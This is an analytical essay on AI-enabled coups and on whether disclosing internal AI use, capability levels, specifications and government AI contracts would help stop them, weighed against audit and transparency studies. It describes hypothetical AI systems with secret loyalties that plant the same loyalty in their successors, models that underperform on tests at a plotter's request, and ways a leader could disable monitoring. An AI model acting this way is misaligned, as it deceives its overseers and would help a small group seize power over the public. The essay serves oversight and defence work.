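# Disclosure of Internal AI Use and Government AI Contracts as a Safeguard Against Secret Power Grabs

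## Secret power grabs with AI, and what could be disclosed

In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a state or illegitimately extend the control they already have. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which the group overthrows the existing legal order. In a milder case, a president might use AI to monitor opponents and outmanoeuvre the courts while elections continue much as before. Either can lead to entrenchment, where elections, courts or rivals can no longer remove those in power.

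Outsiders trying to spot such an attempt early would face secrecy from both AI developers and governments. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, use their best systems internally before the public sees them. Governments buy AI for military, intelligence and police work and mostly keep the terms secret.

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A mathematician at Anthropic used one unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the public learned what that model could do because Anthropic chose to show it.

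*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described commercial frontier models in use on the Pentagon's classified systems. Eight companies have agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, though *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. This falls far short of AI replacing soldiers. One official complained to Vincent that staff cannot even build AI agents on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, but outsiders have no comparable information about the classified systems.

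### How AI could let a small group seize power

Coups without AI come in two main kinds. In a military coup, officers send units to take key buildings and announce that they have won. In an executive coup, the head of state removes the checks on the office one by one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gave Venezuela as the clearest full example of an executive coup.

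Both kinds need soldiers to follow the order or officials to carry out the policy, and any of these people can refuse or talk to a journalist. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. By advanced AI they mean systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They stressed in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. Their scenarios are invented, so they aren't evidence of how likely a coup is, but they can help identify which facts would have exposed each plot if outsiders had known them.

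Their first risk factor is an AI workforce that replaces human personnel and obeys only a leader. In the military version, tensions with a rival power are rising and the army buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which takes priority, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. Disclosure could have revealed that the behavioural specification lacked a rule for such conflicts. This document sets out how a model should behave and what it should refuse (developers also call it a model spec or a constitution). A legislator's legal adviser could have found the gap by reading it, provided that it was the version the developer actually used to train the robots.

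A secret loyalty is harder to find. It is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group against the model's stated purpose. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually the military buys some of them. The specification would look proper throughout, but the company's use of its own models would reveal the plot, because one person was directing the systems that built the next model and no other human was checking their work.

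Testing AI systems when a military buys them may be too late, because compromised systems may already have put extensive effort into passing the tests. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that a plot could succeed with only 10% of military systems secretly loyal, if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. An inspection that covered most suppliers could therefore still miss the secretly loyal systems.

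The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. In one scenario, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds, and the president and a few other senior officials keep the most advanced hacking abilities for themselves. Meanwhile, the army is replacing soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. If the officers responsible for the robots had known how good the restricted system was at cyber offence, they could have tried to secure the robots or slowed the purchases. If legislators had known how few people could use the system, they could have demanded access for someone outside the president's circle.

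The three factors reinforce one another, which complicates disclosure. A secretly loyal model could underperform on tests at its master's request, so a company might publish accurate test scores that badly understate what the model can do. Exclusive access to a strong AI adviser could also help a leader work out how to get obedient systems into the army.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10% and called the number "very made up". The estimate shows how seriously he takes the threat, but it is too speculative to support much else.

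### Covert seizures and open erosion

Disclosure helps most against plans that depend on concealment. A secret loyalty is of little use once the army knows about it. Another of Forethought's scenarios, the rapid build-up of a private force, also depends on secrecy. Today that would take many people a long time, and someone would notice. If AI systems and robots did the design and manufacturing, there might be no human witnesses, and formal reporting would have to provide the information that now comes from gossip and resignations.

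A head of state may not need secrecy. Davidson told AXRP that he does not normally picture secret loyalties in an executive coup, because a leader with that much political power could simply claim that government AI ought to be loyal to him. The claim would have some legal cover, since Davidson was not confident that the text of the US Constitution rules out a president's private robot army, though he thinks such an army would plainly violate its intent.

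One of the paper's own scenarios shows that publicity might achieve little here. A popular president publicly announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. The press objects and officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts let him.

Disclosure can still help in such cases, because an open erosion of checks can have covert parts. In Forethought's account of an executive coup, the leader wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns and takes selected opponents to court, mostly in public view. But he also has his AI systems secretly carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The public blames a foreign power, and he uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Proof of who launched it could change what judges and legislators were willing to accept. Disclosure could also supply the details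 behind a public announcement. "Minimal legal checks" could mean many things, and a court asked to rule on them would want to see the actual instructions. These benefits are narrower than those of exposing a plot that depends on secrecy.

### Four things that could be disclosed

The facts that gave the plots away belong to different documents, in different hands.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. Definitions differ on whether it includes models that customers can also use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) count only systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) likewise refers to use only within the provider's organisation. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*,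 Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately drop the word "exclusively" and include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition seems better for studying power grabs, because an executive could use a model that is also on sale to help plant a secret loyalty.

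Charnock and colleagues write mainly about safety and mention concentration of power as one concern among several, but some of the disclosures they propose are closely relevant to the case of the scheming chief executive. Companies would disclose what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how long models run without human steering, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. Existing law may not cover any of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that some duties begin when a company "deploys" a system or places it on the market, which can leave it unclear whether they cover purely internal use.

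**Capability levels.** A capability level is what a model can do in a given domain, as measured by tests. Forethought wants outsiders to know about capabilities in five domains: AI research, military research, cyber, strategy and persuasion. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research, and say broadly where internal models outperform public ones, for instance in cyber offence. Outsiders would learn little from those research tests about strategy or persuasion, the skills most useful to a leader gradually weakening a constitution. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the best models may be close to the maximum score on the tests they name, which would make the scores less informative.

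A government AI contract can show which agency bought which system, for what purposes and under what limits. Forethought sees contracts mainly as a place to set those limits, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Outsiders can rarely check whether the limits exist. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records used in its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

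**Specifications of the models governments use.** Some developers publish a specification for their general products, but it may not describe the models a government has bought. Vincent reported that the Pentagon's versions include models tuned for military use. In the scenario above, the robot soldiers would have had their own specification, which legislators needed to read.

### The transparency measures in the 2025 paper

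Forethought directs most of its transparency proposals at developers. It would prefer full publication wherever that is safe, with fallbacks for sensitive material.

| What developers should share | What it covers | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the models can do, including models in internal use only | The public where possible, otherwise several trusted parties |
| Use | Who uses the systems, for what, and with how much computing power | For military uses and AI research, trusted outsiders, with a redacted version for the public |
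| Specifications | What the developer trained the model to do, and how well it complies | Users always; in high-stakes settings, several parties in full and the public in redacted form |
| Safeguards | Protections against AI-enabled coups | The public where possible, otherwise several trusted parties |
| Risk assessment | The developer's own estimate of the coup risk | The public, in redacted form |

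Where national security, misuse or trade secrets rule out publication, the paper asks developers to inform a significant number of their own employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The list is deliberately broad because informing only the executive branch or senior management would not protect against a power grab by the president or chief executive who leads them.

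The paper also recommends giving auditors enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are justified, with legal protection for whistleblowers as a backstop. A more unusual proposal is to configure AI systems to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup.

The paper's recommendations to governments are mostly about making developers comply. It recommends that governments impose these measures through procurement terms, regulation and legislation, and build enough technical expertise in the executive and the legislature to understand the information they receive. If a state merges frontier development into one central project, the paper recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, ideally along with allied countries. It has no matching list of what governments should disclose about their own purchases, and it does not propose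 publishing contracts. This is a noticeable gap, because the paper considers heads of state and military officials, along with company leaders, the most likely plotters.

Davidson told AXRP that evaluations, transparency, whistleblower schemes and strong AI security institutes together help "a fair bit". The paper treats transparency as one safeguard among several, alongside audits for secret loyalties, rules on what AI may do, and wider access to powerful systems.

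Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. It replies that ending transparency would harm other powerful people, who could resist, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. The second argument seems stronger because it applies before anyone has begun a power grab. The first depends on other powerful people still having the means to resist, and a leader who has spent years replacing officials and soldiers with obedient machines may have left them very little.

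## How disclosure would restrain a power grab, step by step

During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, various military commanders refused their orders. That probably prevented a worse outcome, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from 2026. The check needed no disclosure rule, because the people who received the orders could see what they meant and refuse on the spot. If AI systems take over such work, outsiders have to rebuild the check from separate steps:

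1. The activity leaves a record.
2. Someone discloses the record to people outside the plot.
3. One of those people understands it.
4. Someone with authority, or a large enough group, acts on it.
5. The action succeeds before the plotters have secured control.

There may be no record to disclose, because government AI contracts often require zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps no copy of what officials asked its models to do. Forethought wants comprehensive logging of government AI use, with the logs designated as federal records. It is fairly hopeful about auditing, since AI systems write out their reasoning and create records automatically. In principle, this makes them much easier to audit than human officials, provided someone keeps the logs.

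Disclosure is weakest for models in internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that outsiders can see and test a publicly released model but get no comparable signal when a developer deploys one internally. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what developers should disclose about these deployments.

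Even specialists need time and access to understand what they receive. METR is an independent evaluator, an outside organisation with access to test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A legislator's aide with a redacted summary would have had little chance of finding them. A power grab may also be harder to recognise than a software flaw. Forethought's 2025 coup paper warns that some misuse is hard to distinguish from legal activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only across many sessions.

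Then someone has to act. Legislators have more reason to do so when a rival party holds the presidency, and prosecutors or soldiers may wait to see whether others will join them.

### Detection, deterrence and early warning

Disclosure could restrain a power grab in three ways. It could expose a plot under way, but only if all five steps work. It could deter someone from starting a plot, if they expect to be exposed and to fail. And it could give early warning that a dangerous capability exists, so that others can build defences before anyone tries to misuse it.

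Early warning probably requires the least from outsiders, since nobody has to prove bad intent. Officers warned of a jump in offensive cyber capabilities can secure their systems whether or not anyone plans an attack. The information can also be fairly coarse. For instance, a shift of computing power and staff towards internal use can indicate how fast a company is automating its research. But defenders must spend money on a threat that has no culprit yet, and they may put off doing so.

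About a quarter of known coup events since 1945 ended at the planning stage, which gives a rough idea of how often plots fail before anyone acts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts.

That is not a detection rate, because it omits plots that nobody discovered and some conspiracies may have collapsed without exposure. Governments also have reasons to invent plots, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) defines thwarted plots as those that government officials reported. Classifications can also change. The Cline Center reclassified a December 2022 Brazilian case from "attempted coup" to "conspiracy".

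### A simple model of the chain

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p₁ to p₅ be the chances that the five steps work, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have worked. The chance of stopping an attempt is then

P(stop) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

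The benefit of improving one step equals the size of the improvement multiplied by the product of the other four, so the value of better disclosure depends heavily on how well those other steps work.

| Disclosure step improves | Other four steps | Chance of stopping the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 to 1.0 | All at 0.8 | Rises from 0.33 to 0.41 |
| From 0.1 to 0.8 | All at 0.8 | Rises from 0.04 to 0.33 |
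| From 0.1 to 0.8 | Three at 0.8, success of the action at 0.05 | Rises from 0.003 to 0.02 |

Someone who thinks disclosure would do a great deal probably has the middle row in mind, where capable legislators and courts are ready to act and lack only the facts. A sceptic has the bottom row in mind, where the plotters still have a 98% chance of success after an eightfold improvement in disclosure. After that improvement, raising the chance that the action succeeds from 0.05 to 0.25 would raise the total chance of stopping the plotters from 0.02 to 0.10, while perfect disclosure would raise it only to about 0.026.

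A plot might also give outsiders more than one opportunity to stop it. Two independent chains, each with a 0.33 chance of working, would together stop an attempt about 55% of the time, and three would stop it about 70% of the time. This is the best argument for informing several bodies instead of one, though it depends on the chains being independent.

Nobody has measured these chances for AI-enabled power grabs. Field experiments on audits and publicity offer some evidence about ordinary government, where the stakes are much lower.

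### When the risk of exposure deters

Suppose a plotter would gain V from success and suffer a penalty C if stopped, and let s be the chance of being stopped. The expected value of trying is (1 − s)V − sC. This is negative, so a plotter who weighs only these things stays put, when

s > V / (V + C)

The same condition appears in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), which models people deciding whether to join a coup. A participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, so with a chance of success P the expected payoff is Pb − (1 − P)k. The participant is indifferent when P = 1/(1 + b/k). Replacing b with V, k with C and P with 1 − s gives the threshold above.

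If an official values seizing power at 20 units and puts the penalty for failure, perhaps a long prison sentence, at 60, the chance of being stopped must exceed a threshold of 20/80, or 0.25, to deter an attempt. The five-step chain stops 33% of attempts, so the expected value of trying is 0.67 × 20 − 0.33 × 60, or about −6, and the official is deterred. If the prize is instead worth 540 and the penalty is unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the expected value to about +343. Each of the five steps would then have to work about 98% of the time to deter the official.

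An AI-enabled coup could plausibly offer a prize of that size. Forethought argues that the coup's leaders might stay in power indefinitely, and that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually bring effective control over the rest of the world. Penalties cannot grow to match, because a plotter can lose no more than their life and fortune. As V increases, the threshold approaches 1, so deterrence works only if the plotter is nearly certain to fail. Detection and early warning can still work however badly the plotter wants to win.

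Deterrence should work better on helpers than on the leader of a power grab. An engineer who might get a promotion for hiding a secret loyalty in a model has little to gain and still risks prison. But AI systems could replace these helpers, leaving the decision to the person with the most to gain.

Historical plotters seem to have faced more evenly balanced risks and rewards. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate of coups reflects the plotters' risk–reward ratio. The success rate stays near one-half even as attempts become much rarer. In the formula above, a plotter who moves at even odds has a V roughly equal to C. If AI raised V, plotters might accept far worse odds, and both reckless and successful attempts could become more common.

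Capozza's argument also affects how to judge a disclosure rule, because a rule that deterred people might reduce the number of attempts without making the remaining ones fail more often. Baker and colleagues find a similar pattern in coups generally, with attempts falling over time while success rates stay fairly stable. They caution that stronger regimes, weaker incentives or changes in information could each explain the decline.

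Deterrence depends on how likely the plotter thinks failure is, and disclosure can lower that estimate as well as raise it. An ambitious executive who reads a published account of weak safeguards learns that the odds of success are good. Baker and colleagues also found that country-years with coup attempts scored higher on an index of information reliability than those without, and they suggest that better information may help plotters coordinate. The comparison has no controls, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that openness always favours the defenders.

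### One person controlling several steps

Multiplying five separate estimates gives the wrong answer when one person can block several steps. Suppose a single official controls the logs, decides who sees them and commands the investigators, and is honest 80% of the time. Each step then works 80% of the time, but the steps all work or fail together, so the whole chain also works 80% of the time, not the 33% that multiplying would give. The higher figure should not reassure anyone, because in the other 20% of cases the official is the plotter and the chance of stopping the attempt is close to zero.

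A backup also fails if the same person can block both it and the original safeguard. An inspector and an auditor who both depend on the president's permission may amount to a single safeguard, even if they look independent on paper.

Some proposals would prevent a leader from controlling individual steps. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places. Anyone holding a copy could help show whether somebody had later altered the model, although the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty planted during training. The 2026 post proposes that software automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, so that disclosure would not wait for an official's decision. A leader could still try to switch the software off, but if the recipients expected regular reports, a missing report would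 be a warning.

### Lead time

Disclosure has to arrive early enough for people to use it. After the first visible sign of a plot, the next report has to come out, and people have to understand it and act on it, before the plot becomes irreversible.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores at each major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under the 90-day limit alone, outsiders would wait about 90 days to hear of something that happened just after a report. If they then needed three weeks to understand it, as long as Rein spent on his tests, and another 60 days to act, their response would come after about 171 days. That would be soon enough to stop a plot that takes a year, but not one that takes four months. A plotter who knows the schedule could also begin the day after a report.

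AI may shorten the time a plot needs. Forethought expects that a leading project's AI systems could eventually contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Reports triggered by events, such as a major model update, would then be much more useful than reports on a fixed schedule. Even a short head start could matter, and according to the 2026 post, a recent executive order gives at least some parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

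Early warning eases the problem because the time to respond begins when a capability appears, possibly long before anyone forms a plan. Governments and developers therefore need the reporting system running by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, because they could not build one during the attempt.

### Do takeovers depend on secrecy?

The 2026 post by Forethought argues that openness protects a society against takeovers, which "typically require secrecy because they violate the preferences of too many people". This assumes that most people would object if they knew, and that the objectors could stop the takeover.

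The record of sitting leaders is evidence against the claim. In a University of Essex thesis, Zhu identified 83 autocoups between 1945 and 2023, meaning improper attempts by incumbents to extend their time in office. Of these, 64 (77%) succeeded, compared with about half of classical coups. Many of the methods were public by nature, such as removing term limits, which succeeded in all ten attempts, and declaring a leader for life, which succeeded in all seven. Zhu argues that incumbents succeed because they move gradually, give their actions legal cover and control the institutions that might resist.

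These figures are evidence against the idea that a takeover usually fails once people can see it. They do not show that openness helps a leader, because incumbents who expected public resistance may never have tried and so would not appear in the data. Also, only 30 of the 83 cases took place in democracies, where public objections should matter more.

Other leaders need surprise more than lasting secrecy. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) defines self-coups as rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting national leaders, and counts 147 of them from 1950 to 2022. Preparations for a self-coup may well be secret, but the public learns of the seizure when it happens. Peruvians, who wanted a stronger military response to the Shining Path insurgency, largely supported Alberto Fujimori's self-coup and re-elected him in 1995, according to TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These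 Inside Coups Succeed*. Pedro Castillo's self-coup in Peru failed in 2022. Both men acted in the open, so secrecy cannot explain why only Fujimori's succeeded.

Baker and colleagues list 198 cases that their data classify as conspiratorial, none of which succeeded. This can't test Forethought's argument, though it seems to support it, because the Cline Center codes "conspiracy" as an outcome separate from realized coups, so these cases are failures by definition.

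Forethought concedes in a footnote that tools to help citizens understand events and coordinate would not stop a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, but says they could matter a lot when a leader erodes checks slowly. Yet Zhu's incumbents did very well with slow, legalistic moves made in full view. Better tools might still help people see what a constitutional amendment would lead to, but publishing the amendment does not achieve that by itself.

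The claim is much stronger for plotters without public office. If the army discovers that a company executive is hiding a secret loyalty, the executive has no electoral mandate or control of the courts to rely on. The army still needs other systems to switch to, however.

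## What studies of governments show about transparency and abuse of power

Researchers have run many experiments on exposing officials who steal road money, overpay friendly contractors or neglect their parliamentary duties, but none on exposing coup plotters. In several of them, a lottery decided whose conduct would be exposed, which separates the effect of exposure from other differences between open and closed governments. The results are evidence about three steps for which the simple model above used only invented numbers: whether people take in what they learn, whether anyone acts on it, and whether officials behave better because they expect someone to act.

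### Audits backed by courts and elections

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each town, checking accounts and inspecting building work. Their findings went to prosecutors, the municipal legislature and the media. In one case from Bahia, a firm with no construction experience collected R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and it gave the mayor's family an apartment.

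*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared 205 first-term mayors audited before the October 2004 elections with 168 audited afterwards. Re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower for the mayors audited before the elections, which is not a clear difference given the standard error of 5.3. This average mixes opposite effects, because some reports were unfavorable and others cleared the mayor. Where auditors had found two corrupt violations, releasing the report before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, from a base of roughly 40%. With three violations, the reduction was almost 14 points.

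These figures are less certain than their fame suggests. The preferred estimate excludes 11 municipalities with more than five violations and is still significant only at the 10% level. Including them cuts the estimated penalty per violation by nearly half, and the true penalty could easily be zero. However, a model that allows a curved relationship between violations and the penalty, fitted to all 373 municipalities, finds a significant drop of about 18 points at three violations. Voters probably punished the worse mayors, but it's hard to say by how much.

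Exposure can lead voters to punish past theft, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tested whether it also prevents later theft. They could do this because the lottery that selected municipalities for audit kept running, and some were selected more than once. By February 2015 it had produced 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Municipalities with an earlier audit had about 8% less corruption than those facing their first, and an audit made later legal action against officials 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues found no matching fall in mismanagement, which suggests that the audits restrained dishonest officials rather than teaching careless ones to keep better books.

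*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with government money. In 283 of them, officials learned before construction started that central government auditors would check the project and read out the results at an open village meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. After the roads were finished, Olken's own engineers dug core samples, priced the materials and interviewed workers to estimate what each road had actually cost. In villages without the promised audit, about 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing. The audits reduced this by roughly 8 percentage points.

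Auditing during construction as well as afterwards didn't seem to make a difference, so most of the effect probably came from the threat of an audit. Yet a practically certain audit reduced the missing money by less than a third. Olken argues that this was because an audit did not make punishment certain. The auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which might embarrass an official without supporting a prosecution. In the five-step chain, the audits brought disclosure close to 100% but left the later steps nearly as weak as before.

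In the audited villages, more of the project's jobs also went to relatives of the people running it, and the auditors weren't checking who got the jobs. This suggests that officials adapted to the audits, and that a rule exposing one kind of abuse can push people towards another. The evidence on motive isn't conclusive, though, because an official who wants a good road might hire relatives he trusts.

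Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders demand records, whereas audits depend on a government choosing to inspect. Adriana Cordis and Patrick Warren, in *Sunshine as Disinfectant* (2014), studied American states that replaced a weak law with a strong one. Corruption convictions of state and local officials roughly doubled after the change and then declined. Cordis and Warren interpret this as better detection at first, followed by a fall of about 20% in corrupt acts. States did not adopt these laws at random, and a state that strengthens its law may also be fighting corruption in other ways, so the result is less secure than Olken's. It still shows why a count of scandals is a poor measure of a disclosure rule, since a rule that works could produce more scandals in its first years.

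### Uganda's newspaper campaign

The best-known example of publicity reducing corruption comes from Ugandan primary schools. The central government paid a grant for each pupil through district officials, and surveyors compared what the government had sent with what schools had received. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) reports that the average school received 24% of its grant in 1995 and the median school received nothing. Local officials and politicians had kept most of the rest. The government then began printing the monthly transfers to each district in the national newspapers and their local-language editions, so head teachers could find out when money had arrived. By 2001, the average school was receiving 82% of its grant.

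Much else changed in those six years, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. Reinikka and Svensson instead used each school's distance from the nearest newspaper outlet to estimate the effect of information. Head teachers closer to an outlet scored better on a test about the grant's formula and payment dates, and their schools received more of the money. An increase of one standard deviation in a head teacher's knowledge was associated with a gain of 44 percentage points in the share received. The estimate is valid only if distance affects a school's grant solely through what the head teacher knows. That is a strong assumption because remote schools differ from others in many ways, though Reinikka and Svensson ran many tests to support it.

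In *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, Hubbard (2007) accepted that information mattered but argued that it had received too much credit. Over the same period, Uganda began paying each grant into a separate account instead of sending districts one undivided block of money. It also abolished compulsory school fees, which made the grant a national political issue. Among other conditions, donors required that three-quarters of schools receive at least half of their entitlement, and the ministry ran its own audits. Schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than schools without, while the overall rise was 58 points. The 14-point gap may understate the effect of publicity, since posters and radio also reached schools without newspapers, but it is far smaller than the overall rise. Reinikka and Svensson had once suggested that the campaign explained nearly 75%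 of the improvement, but Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind that figure.

Hubbard also recalculated the losses in money instead of percentages. The grant had roughly quadrupled by 2001, so a much smaller stolen share was still a large sum. After inflation, the amount that went missing fell by only 12%. The share is the better measure of how well schools could defend their entitlement, and the amount is the better measure of how much officials could still take.

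*Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, a replication by Maria Kuecken and Marie-Anne Valfort, confirms the central finding that the campaign reduced the capture of grants. It also confirms that enrolment rose, if an improved measure of enrolment is used, but does not support the claim that pupils learned more. An earlier version from 2015 was titled *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, so Kuecken and Valfort seem to have changed their view of the learning gains.

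According to Hubbard, the first disclosure was the original survey, which mainly informed the government and its donors, a detail the popular version of the story leaves out. They learned that money was disappearing between the capital and the schools, and they made reforms. Newspaper coverage came later, and people with power over the budget had acted on the information before most parents heard of it.

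### Telling voters

If exposure works through elections, informing voters should have some effect. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this. Separate research teams planned seven experiments in six countries, agreed on common measures, and registered their joint analysis before seeing any data. They also committed to publishing whatever they found, because journals tend to favour positive results. One planned study, on candidates with criminal records in India, did not go ahead. The other six took place in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with two in Uganda.

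Each team gave individual voters accurate, nonpartisan information about an incumbent in the two months before an election, by flyer, text message or video. The information ranged from attendance in parliament to irregularities in municipal spending. Most teams had first asked voters what they believed, so they could tell whether the facts would be good or bad news to each person. Voters had much to learn, since the correlation across the studies between their beliefs about their politicians and the politicians' actual performance was only 0.05.

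The information had almost no measurable effect on voting. Among voters who received bad news, support for the incumbent rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −2.8 to 3.5). The estimate for good news was similar, and turnout did not measurably change. The pooled sample of 24,007 observations was large enough to detect a change of about five percentage points, so the analysis may have missed a smaller effect. The campaigns also did not change voters' views of the politicians' honesty or effort, which suggests that the process failed before people voted.

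These results seem hard to reconcile with evidence from Brazil, where audit reports seem to have led to mayors losing office. One of the six experiments also took place in Brazil, and telling voters whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts had no clear effect. The most plausible explanation is the difference in how voters got the news. The media reported the federal audit findings, and rival candidates campaigned on them. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger showed the findings on a large screen downtown and won by 200 votes. The experiments told people individually, in private. Three of the teams also tried presenting the information in public, which raised support for incumbents when the news was good. But one study accounts for most of that effect, and bad news still had none. Alternatively, the Brazilian audit result may overstate what publicity can do. The preregistered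 experiments deserve more weight on how voters respond to a leaflet, but they provide little evidence about an opposition campaign built around a scandal.

Telling politicians that voters will see their record does not reliably help. Humphreys and Weinstein (2012) published scorecards on Ugandan members of parliament. Voters were strongly receptive to such information in surveys, but when the scorecards were distributed in constituencies, the study found no evidence that members changed their conduct or became more likely to lose their seats.

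Exposure can also make people withdraw from politics. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment across 2,360 precincts in 12 Mexican municipalities. One week before the 2009 municipal elections, households in randomly chosen precincts received flyers reporting what share of a federal infrastructure fund the mayor had spent corruptly. Other precincts received similar flyers about ordinary spending, for comparison, and most received none. The changes below are in percentage points of registered voters, relative to the precincts with the comparison flyers.

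| Share of the fund reported as corruptly spent | Turnout | Votes for the incumbent's party | Votes for challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Up to 33% | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| 33% to 66% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Above 66% | −7.0 | −2.6 | −4.5 |

Challengers as a group lost more votes than the party whose mayor had misspent the money. Chong and colleagues suggest that voters took the news as evidence about all politicians, and the effects were larger where challengers had been local legislators, a job with a poor reputation. The figures in the bottom row rest on only two of the 12 municipalities, and the pattern is uneven, since moderate corruption had no clear effect. The direction is still worrying, because an incumbent who wants to entrench himself would benefit if disgusted opposing voters stayed home.

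But in the other Mexican experiment, one of the six that Dunning and colleagues pooled, information about municipal spending raised the incumbent's vote share in official returns, though by less where auditors had found more malfeasance. Even a report of serious corruption may reassure voters who had expected worse.

### Disclosure under authoritarian rule

All of these studies took place where elections gave officials something to lose. In Vietnam, however, the ruling Communist Party controls who can run for the National Assembly. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, gave extra publicity to the activities of a random sample of its delegates. Donors had been funding such transparency projects on the theory that the media and civic groups could stand in for voters.

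The publicity did not improve delegates' performance. Malesky and colleagues found that the delegates with the most exposure took part less and had worse prospects of re-election, probably because they worried more about displeasing the party than about disappointing the public, and a wider audience made critical remarks more dangerous. James Anderson of the World Bank disputed the finding in a published comment, *Sunshine Works*. If the finding holds, it suggests that publicity about a government's critics can help the government discipline them. A rule that reveals who asked awkward questions in a closed committee might therefore help a would-be autocrat more than it helps the committee.

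*Information, Democracy, and Autocracy* (2018), by James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland, is the main work on transparency at the level of whole regimes. It measures transparency by how much economic data a government reports to the World Bank. More transparent democracies were less likely to break down. More transparent autocracies faced more mass unrest, but when one fell, another autocracy usually replaced it. Autocrats could also use the threat of unrest to keep their own elite united.

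Of all these studies, the one by Hollyer and his co-authors most directly addresses whether a constitutional government survives, which is the outcome that matters here. It is also the furthest from an experiment, because governments choose what to report. A democracy that can produce good statistics probably has competent officials and settled institutions, which would protect it anyway. Figures on output or employment are also very different from the secret information that would expose a plot. The comparison gives some reason to think that openness and democratic stability go together, but much less reason to think that a particular disclosure rule would prevent a takeover.

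### When disclosure changed conduct

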